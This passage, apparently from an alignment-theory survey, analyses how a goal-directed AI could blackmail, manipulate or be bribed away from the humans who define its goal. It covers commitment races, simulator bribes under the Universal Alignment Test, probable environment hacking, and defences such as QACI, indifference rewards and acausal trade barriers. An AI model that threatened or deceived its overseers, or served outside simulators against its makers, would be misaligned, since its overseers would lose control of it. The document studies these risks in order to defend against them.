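Proofs suit M and H better than simulation does, because M could prove something about H without running H. But Löb's theorem applies to blackmail as well as to cooperation. Suppose M threatens if it can prove that H will yield, and H yields if it can prove that M will threaten. If "M threatens and H yields" were provable, both would act on the proof and make it true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. Cooperation by mutual proof solves a problem of trust between players who want the same outcome, but M and H want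 different outcomes, and the theorem supports whichever one is built into their programs. It might also be very hard, even for M, to prove anything about H, because H is a model of a human brain. H could help by handing its verdict over to a short program.

### Making a failed threat less harmful

*Safe Pareto improvements* are meant for agents who may never agree on who should give way. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines them as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022 for people who send representatives to play a game on their behalf. They showed that these people can sometimes give their representatives a different game in which everyone does at least as well as in the original. The people need only make two mild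 assumptions about how their representatives would have played the original game.

An older idea, the *surrogate goal*, shows how this works. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later. An agent adopts a goal it would not otherwise care about, and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against what it really values. A blackmailer can then threaten the surrogate goal instead, and nobody suffers much if the threat fails.

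H might choose a crater on the Moon and treat filling it with gravel as a disaster. In the function it writes for M, H subtracts 0.79 from V's score if anyone fills the crater. M can now threaten to fill the crater instead of harming the world. If H refuses, M fills the crater and still serves V, which gives it 0.8 − 0.79 = 0.01. Harming the world would have given it 0. Suppose H yields to either threat 90% of the time. M then slightly prefers to threaten the crater, because it gets more if H refuses.

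| | M's expected utility | H's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| M threatens the world | 0.900 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.27 |
| M threatens the crater | 0.901 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35 |

Both sides gain, but H still gives in nine times out of ten. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* presents it as an advantage that such changes don't alter bargaining power. That makes the changes easier to accept for the side that expects to win, but it doesn't help an H whose main problem is that it gives in too often.

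H also has to include the crater in the function it writes, even though it would prefer to leave it out. If H left it out, M would get 0.8 after a failed threat and could threaten at no risk. Once M had switched to the crater, H would like to refuse every time, since the gravel does no real harm. H has to resist this too, because an M that foresaw it would go back to threatening the world.

Much of the agenda is about whether agents would agree to these arrangements. If both sides expect conflict to do them little harm, they may make bolder demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues earlier gave conditions under which every agent would choose to take part and conflict would leave no agent worse off than conceding completely. In the example, conceding completely would give H 0.3 and M 0.8. But an M that could count on 0.8 after a failed threat would lose nothing by threatening. H should therefore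 take part only if M would have made the same threat without the arrangement. DiGiovanni regards the precise statement of that condition as an open question.

The agenda argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment. If the order is reversed, the agent making the demands has nothing at stake in the threats against it.

Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification. The original argument shows only that the new instructions are better than telling the representatives to play the real game, not that they are better than every other instruction someone might have given.

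Verification is also difficult, because H can never check on M, although M can check on H by working out the verdict. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments which can be checked only after the event. It gives efficient ways to decide whether an improvement exists in some cases and shows that the question is computationally hard in others.

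### Commitment races

All these arrangements need agents that think carefully before they commit themselves. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may be under pressure to commit themselves without doing so. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless its reputation is at stake. When two of these agents meet, each wants the other to have to accept its commitment.

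"First" again refers to each agent's own timeline of thinking and learning about the other, not to clock time. An agent gives way to any commitments it learns of before making its own, so it has a reason to commit before it has learned very much. The danger is that both agents do so. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands excessive, and neither can stop the war that follows.

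One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* accepts that they would weigh the advantage of speed against the value of further thought, but predicts that the pressure would make them commit too soon, before they understood all they needed to. Another objection is that brutal threats are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its code and prove to others that it had done so, and that it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He was not certain that the problem was large.

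M can have a reason to commit itself before studying H's policy. Suppose H refuses any maximiser that has studied its policy, but might make an exception for one that committed itself beforehand, since refusing could not change what that maximiser does. M thinks, from a general knowledge of people, that H is 85% likely to yield in that case. If M studies H first, it will meet a refusal, serve V and get 0.8. If it instead commits itself blindly to harming the world if H refuses, it expects 0.85, so it prefers to do this despite a 15% chance of ruin. If H made no exception, a maximiser that knew this would not threaten, but a blind one still might, and H would then get 0 instead of 0.3.

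The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argued that agents have less reason to hurry than this suggests. They can think for as long as they like, provided they settle on a commitment before they simulate the other side and do not make their reasoning so complicated that nobody can read the result. The essay also recommends retaliating in proportion, so that small misjudgements stay small. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits itself to taking 51% and leaving 49% for the other. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is each side's final percentage, then

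*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

so *x* = 47. The overlap of two points costs them six points of the pie between them. Larger overlaps are much more expensive. By the same rule, two agents that each insisted on 60% would end up with 20% apiece.

Within days, the essay's author saw that the exception H might make for a blind maximiser might be a fatal flaw. An agent that yields only to opponents who bound themselves without knowing about the exception does better against those opponents, and doesn't encourage anyone who does know about it. But if enough agents reason this way, binding oneself blindly becomes a winning strategy again. A commenter suggested that agents should refuse to yield because of the opponent's earlier decision to become inflexible. If agents usually profit by making themselves inflexible, others will come to suspect every inflexible agent of having done so, and will refuse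 to yield to it. This would deter M only if its early reasoning took account of what H would do, before M had studied H in any detail. The essay's author found this plausible but was less certain than before that such races would end fairly.

### Commitments made from an early guess

An updateless agent makes the problem worse because it in effect makes all its commitments at once, based on its initial probabilities. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), questions whether an agent should trust those probabilities that much. His argument builds on the counterfactual mugging puzzle, in which Omega, an imaginary and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 after tails. An updateless agent pays after tails because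 the policy of paying looked good before the toss.

In Demski's version, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss, and an updateless agent keeps paying forever. He suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel they were throwing money away for a world that never existed. He suggests, as a possible principle, that an agent should eventually update on any given fact, though not necessarily right away. Starting probabilities broad enough to allow learning also cover many nonsensical possibilities. An agent that once thought it equally likely to wake up on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward a different way of choosing might act to please the lizards even on Earth.

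*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an imaginary critic who objects that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own starting probabilities, and would have a reason to rebuild itself if it expected to abandon them later. Demski replies that no one has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. He also argues that people do not know exactly what their starting probabilities are, so they would want an AI acting for them to keep learning about those probabilities rather than act forever on a first guess.

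This matters for an M that put the chance of H yielding at 0.9, committed itself to the threat, and then worked out that H had written V. A classic updateless M holds the world at 0 for as long as it acts. An open-minded M would eventually accept that H had refused and begin to serve V. If H could foresee this, and expected the world to recover enough to average more than 0.3 over the whole period, H would do better to refuse. According to a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original idea also allowed agents to revise their starting probabilities when they became aware of new possibilities. An M that had settled on its threat before realising that H could write Z might therefore reconsider.

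But an open-minded H would also give in more easily under prolonged pressure. H refuses for the sake of the case in which its refusal stops M from making a threat at all. If H has concluded that M is threatening, then that case did not happen, like heads when a coin has landed tails, and H has centuries in which it could stop caring about it.

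## Designs meant to close the channel

If H might give in to a threat, a designer can try to ensure that M gains nothing when H does. The designer would then not need to find a person who could hold out for centuries.

### Keeping M out of the deliberation

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's essay, one participant described the task as a reverse AI box. An AI box is a sealed computer from which a dangerous AI can answer questions but cannot act on the outside world. Here H is in the box, and the AI outside must not get in. The participant concluded that H's program should take no input and should output its result blindly. H should also avoid running M on its own computers, but the participant did not consider this an additional problem, since H must avoid running any hostile AI. H could let M in once it was powerful enough to do so safely.

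Christiano's construction already takes no input, which rules out messages. But M's influence doesn't depend on messages or on H running M, because H may be able to work out M's policy from M's goal with a short argument. Closing the channel would require forbidding H to reason about M's policy. Designers can remove the input and H's computers, but H would still know that a maximiser's utility depends on the answer.

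On the earlier figures, the conditional policy is worthwhile only if H judges M's policy correctly more than 87.5% of the time. H could therefore still safely know some general facts about M, as long as it didn't work out what M would do after each verdict. But H could deduce M's policy from the facts it most needs to write a good instruction, such as M's goal and how M makes decisions.

Another participant raised this difficulty in 2012, saying that H will want to know how M would act on each instruction. Suppose that a function written without considering M would bring the world only to 0.7, because H could not adapt it to M. If H studies M, it can reach 0.8, but M may then threaten it. If H would yield to a threat and end up with 0.3, studying M is worth 0.8 − 0.5*b*, where *b* is the probability of a threat. Not studying M is better if *b* is above 0.2. H has less to fear from studying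 M if M knows that H would refuse, so not studying M mainly suits people who doubt their own resolve.

The commenter who argued in 2013 that H could postpone bargaining until it was ready worried more about M. If M's decision theory was faulty, it might lose its own bargaining games and effectively abandon the goal. Another participant agreed that the problem would go away if the simulated researchers could resist all blackmail while knowing that a powerful AI existed and that they were in a simulation.

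Delay helps against threats only if H uses it to become able to refuse, or if H eventually delivers V without ever considering the question. If H ignores M for three centuries but then studies M's policy and yields, M has the same motive to threaten as if H had yielded on the first day.

### How QACI finds and questions its user

Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, proposes a different design called the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. In it, H is a real person, the *user*, as they would have behaved over a period of about a week before M's launch if a file on their computer had contained a question.

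The user has a computer generate a random file several gigabytes long and looks at it straight away. In the real world it contains noise, and the user carries on with the launch. If it had contained readable text, the user would have treated it as a question, worked on it for about a week and saved an answer in another file. The goal is defined in terms of what that answer would have been.

Expressing this mathematically requires locating the file among all possible universes. The definition uses pairs of programs to do this. One splits the state of a universe into the file and everything else, and the other reassembles the universe with a different file of the same length. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. A random file of this size is very unlikely to occur anywhere else, so a pair that locates it has probably located the user's computer.

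The definition finds the answer similarly, in the future of the altered universe. The user marks the answer with a cryptographic signature, which M should be unable to compute. In their full mathematical version, Leake and Persson also make the definition favour matching answers that come soonest after the question, so that an AI appearing later cannot substitute its own. They add two large collections of data to identify the right universe, one from before the random file and one from between the file and M's launch.

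The question is always the same, essentially a request for a good way of scoring actions. M doesn't choose the question, because M would choose one that manipulated the user into a convenient answer.

Because a week is short, the user may answer with a mathematical expression that calls the procedure again with a new question, such as the user's notes so far. The next copy of the user reads the notes and starts another week. The calls can branch, so if a truck hits the user in one of these weeks, the others can continue without that answer. The process ends when an answer evaluates to a scoring function, which gives each possible action a number between 0 and 1.

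One reader pointed out that a user who always answered "one minus whatever this procedure returns" would leave the procedure without a consistent value. The language the user answers in must therefore be too weak to describe the whole procedure. The reader thought the most elegant fix would be to replace the single procedure with a hierarchy of procedures.

M outputs one action and then stops. The action will almost certainly be to build and launch a better AI. Let *h* be a hypothesis about which universe is real and where the files are in it, let *w*(*h*) be the weight of that hypothesis, and let *u*ₕ be the scoring function that the user returns if *h* is true. M looks for the action *a* with the highest value of

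Σ *w*(*h*) × *u*ₕ(*a*).

The weights depend on how simple the universe is and how easily the programs find the files. They do not depend on *a*.

The design gives the user power over the future, which *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* accepts as intended. M also does not care about the real world and would take it over to get more computing power if it could, so the designers have to seal off everything except its one output. One commenter thought that, with so many constraints, M would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work at all.

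### Whether fixed weights remove the motive

M's calculation has the same form as the fixed-output one. Leake describes the scoring function as the result of a deterministic program that ignores all input, so that M cannot influence it. If M reasons this way, the conditional policy is worth 0.28 and the steady policy 0.82, as before. M then has no motive to threaten even a user who would certainly have yielded.

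But a deterministic program without input does not guarantee this by itself. Christiano's H was also deterministic and took no input, and a functional M could still treat H's verdict as depending on M's policy. In QACI, the formula fixes the weight of each hypothesis, but M cannot compute what the user would answer under each one and has to guess. Leake leaves this kind of uncertainty to the AI, outside the mathematics of the goal. Even if M were certain which universe it was in, it would still need a probability that the user returns E. A functional M could let that probability vary with its policy, and the conditional policy would then be worth 0.92 again.

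Leake describes M both as doing its best to answer a mathematical problem and as ultimately caring only that its output gets as high a score as possible. These descriptions normally amount to the same thing. Someone trying to name the tallest mountain in a range and someone trying to name as tall a mountain as possible would pick the same one, unless their choice could somehow affect the heights. QACI closes the channel if M fits the first description but may leave it open if M fits the second, and the goal definition does not determine which one the designers will build.

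The limit of one action doesn't prevent a threat, because that action could be launching a successor whose behaviour depends on the user's answer. But QACI gives the user an extra defence. Since the user scores actions directly, a user who holds out can give 0 to the launch of any successor that makes threats. In the example, M would then get 0 instead of 0.2 when the threat failed. With a 90% chance that the user yields, the threat would still be worth 0.9 to a functional M, compared with 0.82 for the steady policy.

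The user can also study M closely, because Leake and Persson expect the collections of data to include M's code and a full explanation of QACI. The expressions that the user returns can use both. The user can also run very large computations. In comments on that capability, Leake suggests never using it, or waiting until the researchers inside have proved that any large computation they run is safe. Nothing fundamental prevents the user from running a computation carelessly, so the user has to be careful.

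In the explanatory dialogue, Leake also considers whether users might go mad if they realised that they exist only inside an AI's hypothesis. One character replies that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly anyway, and claims to be one of them. Such a person would know that M was waiting for the answer and have good reason to think about how M would respond.

QACI completely closes the ordinary channel if its definition finds the right user, because M cannot bribe or deceive someone whose answer comes from before M's launch. However, an earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, told the user which action M was considering and asked for a way to score it. M could therefore have looked for an action whose description would persuade the user, in effect sending a message. The sketch caps scores so that an answer from the wrong source cannot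 outweigh the rest, but a persuasive action could still get the maximum.

The fixed question removes this weakness, but the user can easily bring it back by writing a scoring function that shows each action to another copy of the user and asks how good it is. One reader of QACI proposed something very similar, that M should pick the policy that the user rates highest when asked "How good is this policy?". The reader liked this because the user would have to think about only one policy at a time. M's search over policies would then also be a search over messages to the user.

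Leake and Persson consider a different kind of threat, between scoring functions. If the definition finds several possible answerers, it has to combine their scoring functions, and a weighted average rewards exaggeration. Suppose the real user has a weight of 0.9 and scores two actions at 0.80 and 0.75, while a wrongly located answerer has a weight of 0.1 and scores them at 0 and 1. The totals are 0.72 and 0.775, so the second action wins. Leake and Persson tentatively suggest that a bargaining rule called ROSE could replace the average and make such threats harder. This might help against answers planted by hostile simulators, but it would not stop M from threatening the user, because M is not a party to the bargain.

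Leake told a reader that a second version might follow somewhat soon. It would identify the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that M runs on, without needing a random file. The LessWrong posts listed under Leake's name do not seem to include this version. The change would simplify the search for the user but would not affect how M estimates the user's answer.

### Leaving decision theory to the user

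QACI's designers hoped to avoid choosing a decision theory themselves. *one-shot AI, delegating embedded agency and decision theory* says that the user only has to decide that M should take the user's preferred actions under the user's preferred decision theory, though it says this might not work. In the discussion of *all we need is a pointer*, another LessWrong post, one participant considered it unsafe to assume that an AI will have the right decision theory by default.

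Delegation may reopen the channel, depending on when the user's choice takes effect. M has to combine the possible answers before it can follow any of them. If it combines them using fixed probabilities, the user's choice applies only to the successor that M builds.

Suppose the user prefers functional decision theory, so M builds a successor that uses it. If M has already worked out the user's answer and gives the successor V as an explicit goal, the user is safe, because the successor would gain nothing by V's standards if the user had written E.

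But M may not be able to work out the answer. *one-shot AI, delegating embedded agency and decision theory* allows for this, and suggests that M might launch an AI that gathers computing power to find the answer. The essay stresses that this AI would be answering exactly the same question, with the same answer. But while it searches, it is a powerful agent whose goal is whatever the user wrote, and it does not yet know what that is. If it is also functional, it has the same motive to influence the user that M had in the original design. To keep the channel closed, it too would have to hold its probabilities fixed when it reasons about the user.

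M might also try to apply the user's decision theory to its own choice while still unsure what the user will recommend. One crude method is to average the results of the two calculations. If *d* is the probability that the user recommends functional decision theory, the conditional policy is worth

0.28 × (1 − *d*) + 0.92 × *d* = 0.28 + 0.64*d*,

and the steady policy is worth 0.82 either way. M would choose the conditional policy if *d* were above about 0.84.

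This assumes that the user has a 90% chance of yielding, which is implausibly high for someone who firmly believes in functional decision theory. A user who recommended the theory and acted on it would refuse, and the threat would fail. With only a 10% chance of yielding, the conditional policy is worth 0.28 in both calculations. The greater danger is a user who accepts the theory in the abstract, recommends it to M and then gives in because billions of lives are at stake.

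### Rewards that M cannot rig

Designers could change what M is rewarded for instead of how it calculates. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study ways to remove an agent's motive to manipulate an event that its reward depends on.

One example is a robot at a concert venue. Its job at the door is to give wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 each time it asks for identification. Human staff check 1% of the people it hasn't checked, and it loses 1 if they find a mistake. The robot soon gives everyone a wristband. Two-thirds of the people who look under age are under age, so the expected penalty for giving one of them a wristband is less than 0.01, and the wristband lets the robot earn almost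 1 at the bar.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its expected value is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Having a wristband is riggable, so they replace it with the counterfactual event "this person would have a wristband if the robot always asked for identification". The robot cannot affect whether this is true, since it depends only on the person's age. If the bar reward depends on the new event, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The default policy in the definition does not have to be a good one; in this example, always asking for identification would earn the robot −1 on average.

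The designers could replace the event M can rig, "H writes E", with "H would write E if M followed the default policy". The default policy is a program that uses the fixed-output calculation. Suppose H has a 10% chance of writing E in response to that program. Whatever M does, it then has a 10% chance of a reward of 1 and a 90% chance of a reward equal to its score under V. Even a functional M would calculate an expected reward of 0.28 for the conditional policy and 0.82 for the steady policy.

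This works only if H responds to the default program. But H knows that the real M will act on its verdict, so it may think about M instead, and its answer would then depend on M's policy again. To prevent this, the designers would have to deceive H or find someone willing to answer as though the default program were in charge. And if the designers knew how to write the default program, they could run it instead of M.

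The formal guarantee is also limited, because its model leaves out the kind of dependence that causes the problem for a functional M. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, each history begins in a state whose probability is the same for every policy. If H's verdict is part of that initial state, it is unriggable by assumption. They do warn designers to apply their methods to the agent's own model of the world where that differs from the truth, and in a functional M's model, H's verdict varies with M's policy.

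Another method in the paper makes an agent behave as if an event will never happen. For example, an agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it bets, will bet on tails at any odds, as if it were certain of tails. M already gets a fixed reward if E happens, so an M that cannot affect H acts as if H will write V. But the method requires an event that the agent cannot rig. If M can make E more likely, a fixed reward of 1 gives it a reason to do so. If the designers set the reward to 0 instead, M would try to prevent E, but it could still push H towards some other function that was almost as easy to satisfy.

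### Armstrong's barriers to acausal trade

Armstrong proposed a more direct obstacle in *Acausal trade barriers*. He wanted to control AIs by setting them against one another, and feared that they would cooperate acausally instead.

In his example, Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. They have no contact but reason identically. Each can make either ten of the items the other values or one of the items it values. Since both will make the same choice, each compares getting ten items with getting one, and they cooperate.

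Armstrong then supposes that some event X turns Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, so allowing for the possibility that it does not happen barely affects Clippy's other calculations. Clippy's original utility *p* is the number of paperclips, and Armstrong replaces it with

*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | ¬X),

where the second term is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy never comes on. Stapley's utility changes in the same way.

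If both cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips. It would have made them even if Clippy had never been switched on, because it can't find out whether Clippy was, so Clippy's new utility is about 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, so its new utility is 1 − 0 = 1, and both agents now defect.

The barrier requires X to be nearly certain and the other party to be unable to detect it. Commenters pointed out that the barrier fails against trading partners who can check whether an agent exists. They also argued about how to define X. If X is someone pressing a button, for example, the button might fail. Armstrong preferred to define ¬X as the very unlikely case in which someone presses the button and the AI does not come on. One commenter complained that agents will obviously stop cooperating if someone changes their utilities so that they no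 longer gain from it. Armstrong replied that the formula removes an agent's gains from acausal trade, even if nobody knows how large they are, and leaves its gains from direct action.

The barrier appears to work well for M and H. H receives nothing from the real world and cannot tell whether M is on, so H's verdict is the same either way. E also returns 1 in both cases, so a successful threat earns M nothing. If M makes no threat and serves V, the world reaches 0.8, compared with 0.3 without M, and M's new utility is the difference, 0.5. M would therefore rather serve V than obtain E.

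Unlike Stapley, H supplies a *function*, which can depend on whether M is on even though H cannot find out. Suppose M demands a function that returns 1 if a certain pebble lies on a certain rock, and 0 otherwise. If M is on, it can put the pebble there at once, whereas if M is off, the pebble will almost certainly be somewhere else, so M gets credit for the whole difference.

The table assumes that M threatens to harm the world if H refuses, and that H then writes V.

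| | Result if M is on | Result if M is off | M's new utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| M makes no threat and serves V | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| M demands E and H yields | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M demands the pebble function and H yields | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H refuses either demand | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

If *y* is the probability that H yields, demanding the pebble function is worth *y* − 0.3 × (1 − *y*) = 1.3*y* − 0.3 to M. This is more than 0.5 if *y* is above about 0.62, whereas without the barrier M needed to be more than 80% sure that H would yield. The barrier makes the threat more attractive because it reduces what M can get honestly from 0.8 to 0.5 but leaves the maximum for a suitable easy function at 1.

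To solve this, the designers would have to exclude every function that M could satisfy using few resources and that would otherwise go unsatisfied. Forbidding H to mention M would not be enough, since the pebble function doesn't mention M. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual reward avoids this weakness because it depends on what H would write in response to the default program, regardless of which function M demands. But it works only if H actually responds to that program.

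In a follow-up post, Armstrong noted that the barrier also fails if M thinks it may be in a simulation, since whoever runs the simulation can see whether M is on.

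## Bribes from simulators named in the goal

If M thinks it may be in a simulation, it has to consider what whoever runs the simulation wants. The simulator can then put pressure on M by promising it a reward for a particular action. A design called the Universal Alignment Test is especially susceptible to such promises because its goal refers to simulators.

### The Universal Alignment Test

*A robust pointer to human values*, by Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues, describes an AI whose only goal is for an agent with goals like its own to control the universe one level up, the one whose computers may be running ours. A researcher known as plex had the idea, and a small working group developed it.

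Some civilisations may have enormous computers but not know how to make an AI safe. They could simulate worlds like ours, watch how different AI designs treat the people who built them, and hand their universe to a design that treated its makers well. Green and colleagues call these civilisations *aligning simulators*. M can't rule out that it is in one of their simulations, and if it is, it can best get what it wants by serving its apparent makers. The programmers would therefore get an AI that tries hard to find out what they want, even though they never defined human values. They would only have to define "one level up", "control over resources" and a minimum amount of resources.

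M should not try to please the simulators directly. If it guessed at their values and pursued those here, the simulators could predict that an M built in their own universe would ignore their values too, and instead pursue its guess at the values of whoever might be simulating them.

M also doesn't have to think it likely that it is in a simulation. If our universe is not simulated, M gets nothing whatever it does, so it can ignore that case when choosing between its options. It therefore acts as if it were certain of being simulated, even if it puts the chance at one in a trillion. But the rarer the suitable simulators are, the harder it is to predict who else is among the remaining possibilities, and the easier it is for other agents to influence M. The difficulty would grow as humanity spread to other galaxies, since fewer simulators could reproduce so much. Green and colleagues hope that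 M would bind itself early, for instance by building a successor that serves humanity directly and then shutting itself down. They compare this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who does better if he can be relied on to pay later.

### A cheap bribe

In an earlier version, M's only goal was for someone one level up to build and run an agent like it. A hostile superintelligence could exploit this. It simulates M and commits to running M in its own universe if and only if the simulated M immediately builds a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. Running one more program takes few of the superintelligence's resources. An unsimulated M can't tell that it isn't simulated, so it builds the paperclip maximiser too, and the superintelligence gets paperclips in a universe it can never reach.

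Green and colleagues think that such superintelligences may vastly outnumber aligning simulators, and each could make many attempts. Whether they succeed depends on how many of them demand the same thing. Suppose 1% of M's possible simulators are aligning and 99% are hostile. If the hostile ones are split equally among 200 different demands, about 0.5% of all simulators make each demand, and M does better by serving its makers. If a tenth of all simulators want paperclips, M builds the paperclip maximiser. Green and colleagues find it plausible that no demand would stand out, especially to an early M that is deciding whether to commit to refusing bribes, but they prefer not to rely on that.

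A rule of refusing threats would not protect M's makers, because the simulator makes M an offer rather than a threat. M is no worse off than if the simulator had never existed, and only the makers lose.

### The price of a universe

The working group's patch was to give M the goal of *full control* of a universe at least as large as ours appears to be. A hostile simulator then has to give up its own universe to bribe M. In return, it gets everything M could reach in the worlds where M is not simulated. Green and colleagues argue that the simulator would therefore lose at least as much as it gained.

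This is right if the simulator always hands over its universe and gains one that matters as much. But a simulator can promise to hand over its universe with a probability below one, and it may gain every unsimulated world in which people build an AI of this kind. Green and colleagues are less certain of the patch than they would like because they do not know how a simulator would weigh those gains against competition from other bribers.

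Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that M and the simulators agree on the *weight* of each universe, which is how much it counts in these calculations. Unsimulated worlds containing M have a total weight of 100, aligning simulators have 1, and simulators that want paperclips have 5. Aligning simulators always hand over control to an M that serves its makers, so serving its makers is worth 1 to M. If each paperclip simulator promises to hand over its universe with probability *b*, building the paperclip maximiser is worth 5*b*, which is more than 1 if *b* is above 0.2. The paperclip simulators can therefore gain the unsimulated worlds, with their weight of 100, by giving up a total weight of slightly more than 1.

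The patch raises the required bribe from almost nothing to 1, but the bribe is still worth offering. On this model, hostile simulators that can outbid the aligning ones gain by doing so, unless the aligning simulators would hand over more total weight than the unsimulated worlds contain. Elsewhere, Green and colleagues assume something close to the opposite of that exception, when they answer the objection that M might try to hack its way out of a simulation and provoke the simulators into switching our universe off. They reply that we would lose little, because we plausibly exist mostly in unsimulated universes. If so, and if a simulated world counts for about as much as the universe that runs it, the unsimulated worlds have the greater weight and hostile simulators gain from bribery.

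Competition between bribers raises the bribe but doesn't protect M's makers. Suppose simulators with a weight of 4 want staples instead. They can offer M up to 4, so the paperclip simulators have to raise *b* above 0.8, giving up a little over 4 to gain 100. The staple simulators give up nothing when they are outbid, so they risk little by trying.

The weights are uncertain. Universes with simpler laws might count for more, and Green and colleagues worry that they may be underestimating how valuable our universe is to a distant briber. A simulator whose own universe had little weight would gladly trade it for a universe with more.

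Kosoy found another way to reduce what a simulator loses by bribing M. If M really serves whoever builds it, a simulator that wants paperclips loses nothing by handing over its universe, because M will then make paperclips there. Green and colleagues answer that this simulator has just watched M betray its makers for a bribe, and would expect M to do so again if someone another level up offered one. This shows that the simulator would expect to lose something, but not that it would expect to lose its whole universe. If it sees a 30% chance that a later bribe would turn M against it, it expects to lose only 0.3 of its universe with each handover. In the example, the expected loss falls from about 1 universe to about 0.3.

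To find out what bribes are available, M has to think about distant superintelligences, and Green and colleagues consider such thinking one of the main risks of the design. They hope M would avoid modelling superintelligences in detail. M would understand the case for serving its makers long before it could simulate a superintelligence, and it would see that detailed simulations might lead it to act against its makers and so fail the test. But they accept that M might make an exception if one narrow class of superintelligences seemed much more relevant than the rest and M had something to gain. A bribe is also most likely to work in that situation.

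An older proposal, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, value porosity, and utility diversification* (2014), would also give an AI a reason to do what hypothetical superintelligences elsewhere want, but it includes filters to pick out those friendly to humans. To keep hostile ones out, the Universal Alignment Test relies mainly on what a simulator must give up. The test's three key terms still lack mathematical definitions, and nobody knows how to give an AI an exactly specified utility function. According to a status note on their document, Green and colleagues are still trying to fix a specific bribery problem, and their general plan is to merge with and assist QACI, which seems easier to implement and somewhat less likely to end in disaster.

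### Pressure through belief alone

Simulators can influence an agent even if its goal does not mention them. If the agent thinks it may be in a simulation, it has a reason to consider how the simulators will respond to what it does. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called it *anthropic capture* and suggested that a nonexistent simulator might restrain an AI better than a steel door.

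People often raise the idea hoping it would persuade a hostile AI to spare humanity. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that decision theory will not save us this way. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a worldview called Simulation Theology, on the grounds that training and monitoring make a system behave well only while good behaviour serves its interests.

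Anyone able to run simulations could use the same belief against an AI's makers. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose goal refers to the causes of what it senses, such as the programmers typing at its keyboard. Suppose a distant superintelligence runs 1,000 simulated copies of this AI and types to them itself. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 copies, it will conclude that the superintelligence is almost certainly the one typing, and may serve it instead of the programmers. The superintelligence has offered the AI nothing, and the AI is still pursuing its goal but is mistaken about whom the goal refers to. This attack, called *probable environment hacking*, works only if the AI tries to model distant superintelligences.

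Kosoy suggests the name *metacosmology* for the study of which simple physical laws would produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds would want, and what resources they would have. The answers would help predict who is likely to be running simulations. Knowing more about this might make an AI more susceptible to influence from potential simulators. People who studied the subject would also be at risk, and Kosoy thinks they would need to commit beforehand to refusing blackmail from simulators. A designer might in principle give an AI an "atheist prior", initial probabilities that exclude simulations, but Kosoy expects this to be very difficult in practice.

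One sceptic could not imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this sort. Kosoy replied that metacosmology might one day explain the exact values of physical constants that nothing else explained. She also pointed out that how convincing such arguments are depends on who is considering them. A milkmaid has little reason to think that anyone would simulate a world to deceive her, but an AI about to decide the future of the world is an obvious target.

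### Whether PreDCA would resist

Kosoy has proposed PreDCA (*precursor detection, classification and assistance*), a procedure for working out whom an AI should serve. For each hypothesis about the universe, M looks for its own *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented M from existing. The programmer who switched M on is one. If M is in a simulation, the simulator is another, since it could have chosen not to run M. M discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. It then infers what the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses want, and pursues a combination of their goals.

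A critic doubted that M could reliably recognise hostile simulators, because so many are possible and some might closely resemble humans. Kosoy answered that she now relied less on distinguishing humans from other agents. M could instead identify its user by how quickly the two respond to each other. Any agent that responds within a set time would count as a user, and M would discard hypotheses with no user or more than one.

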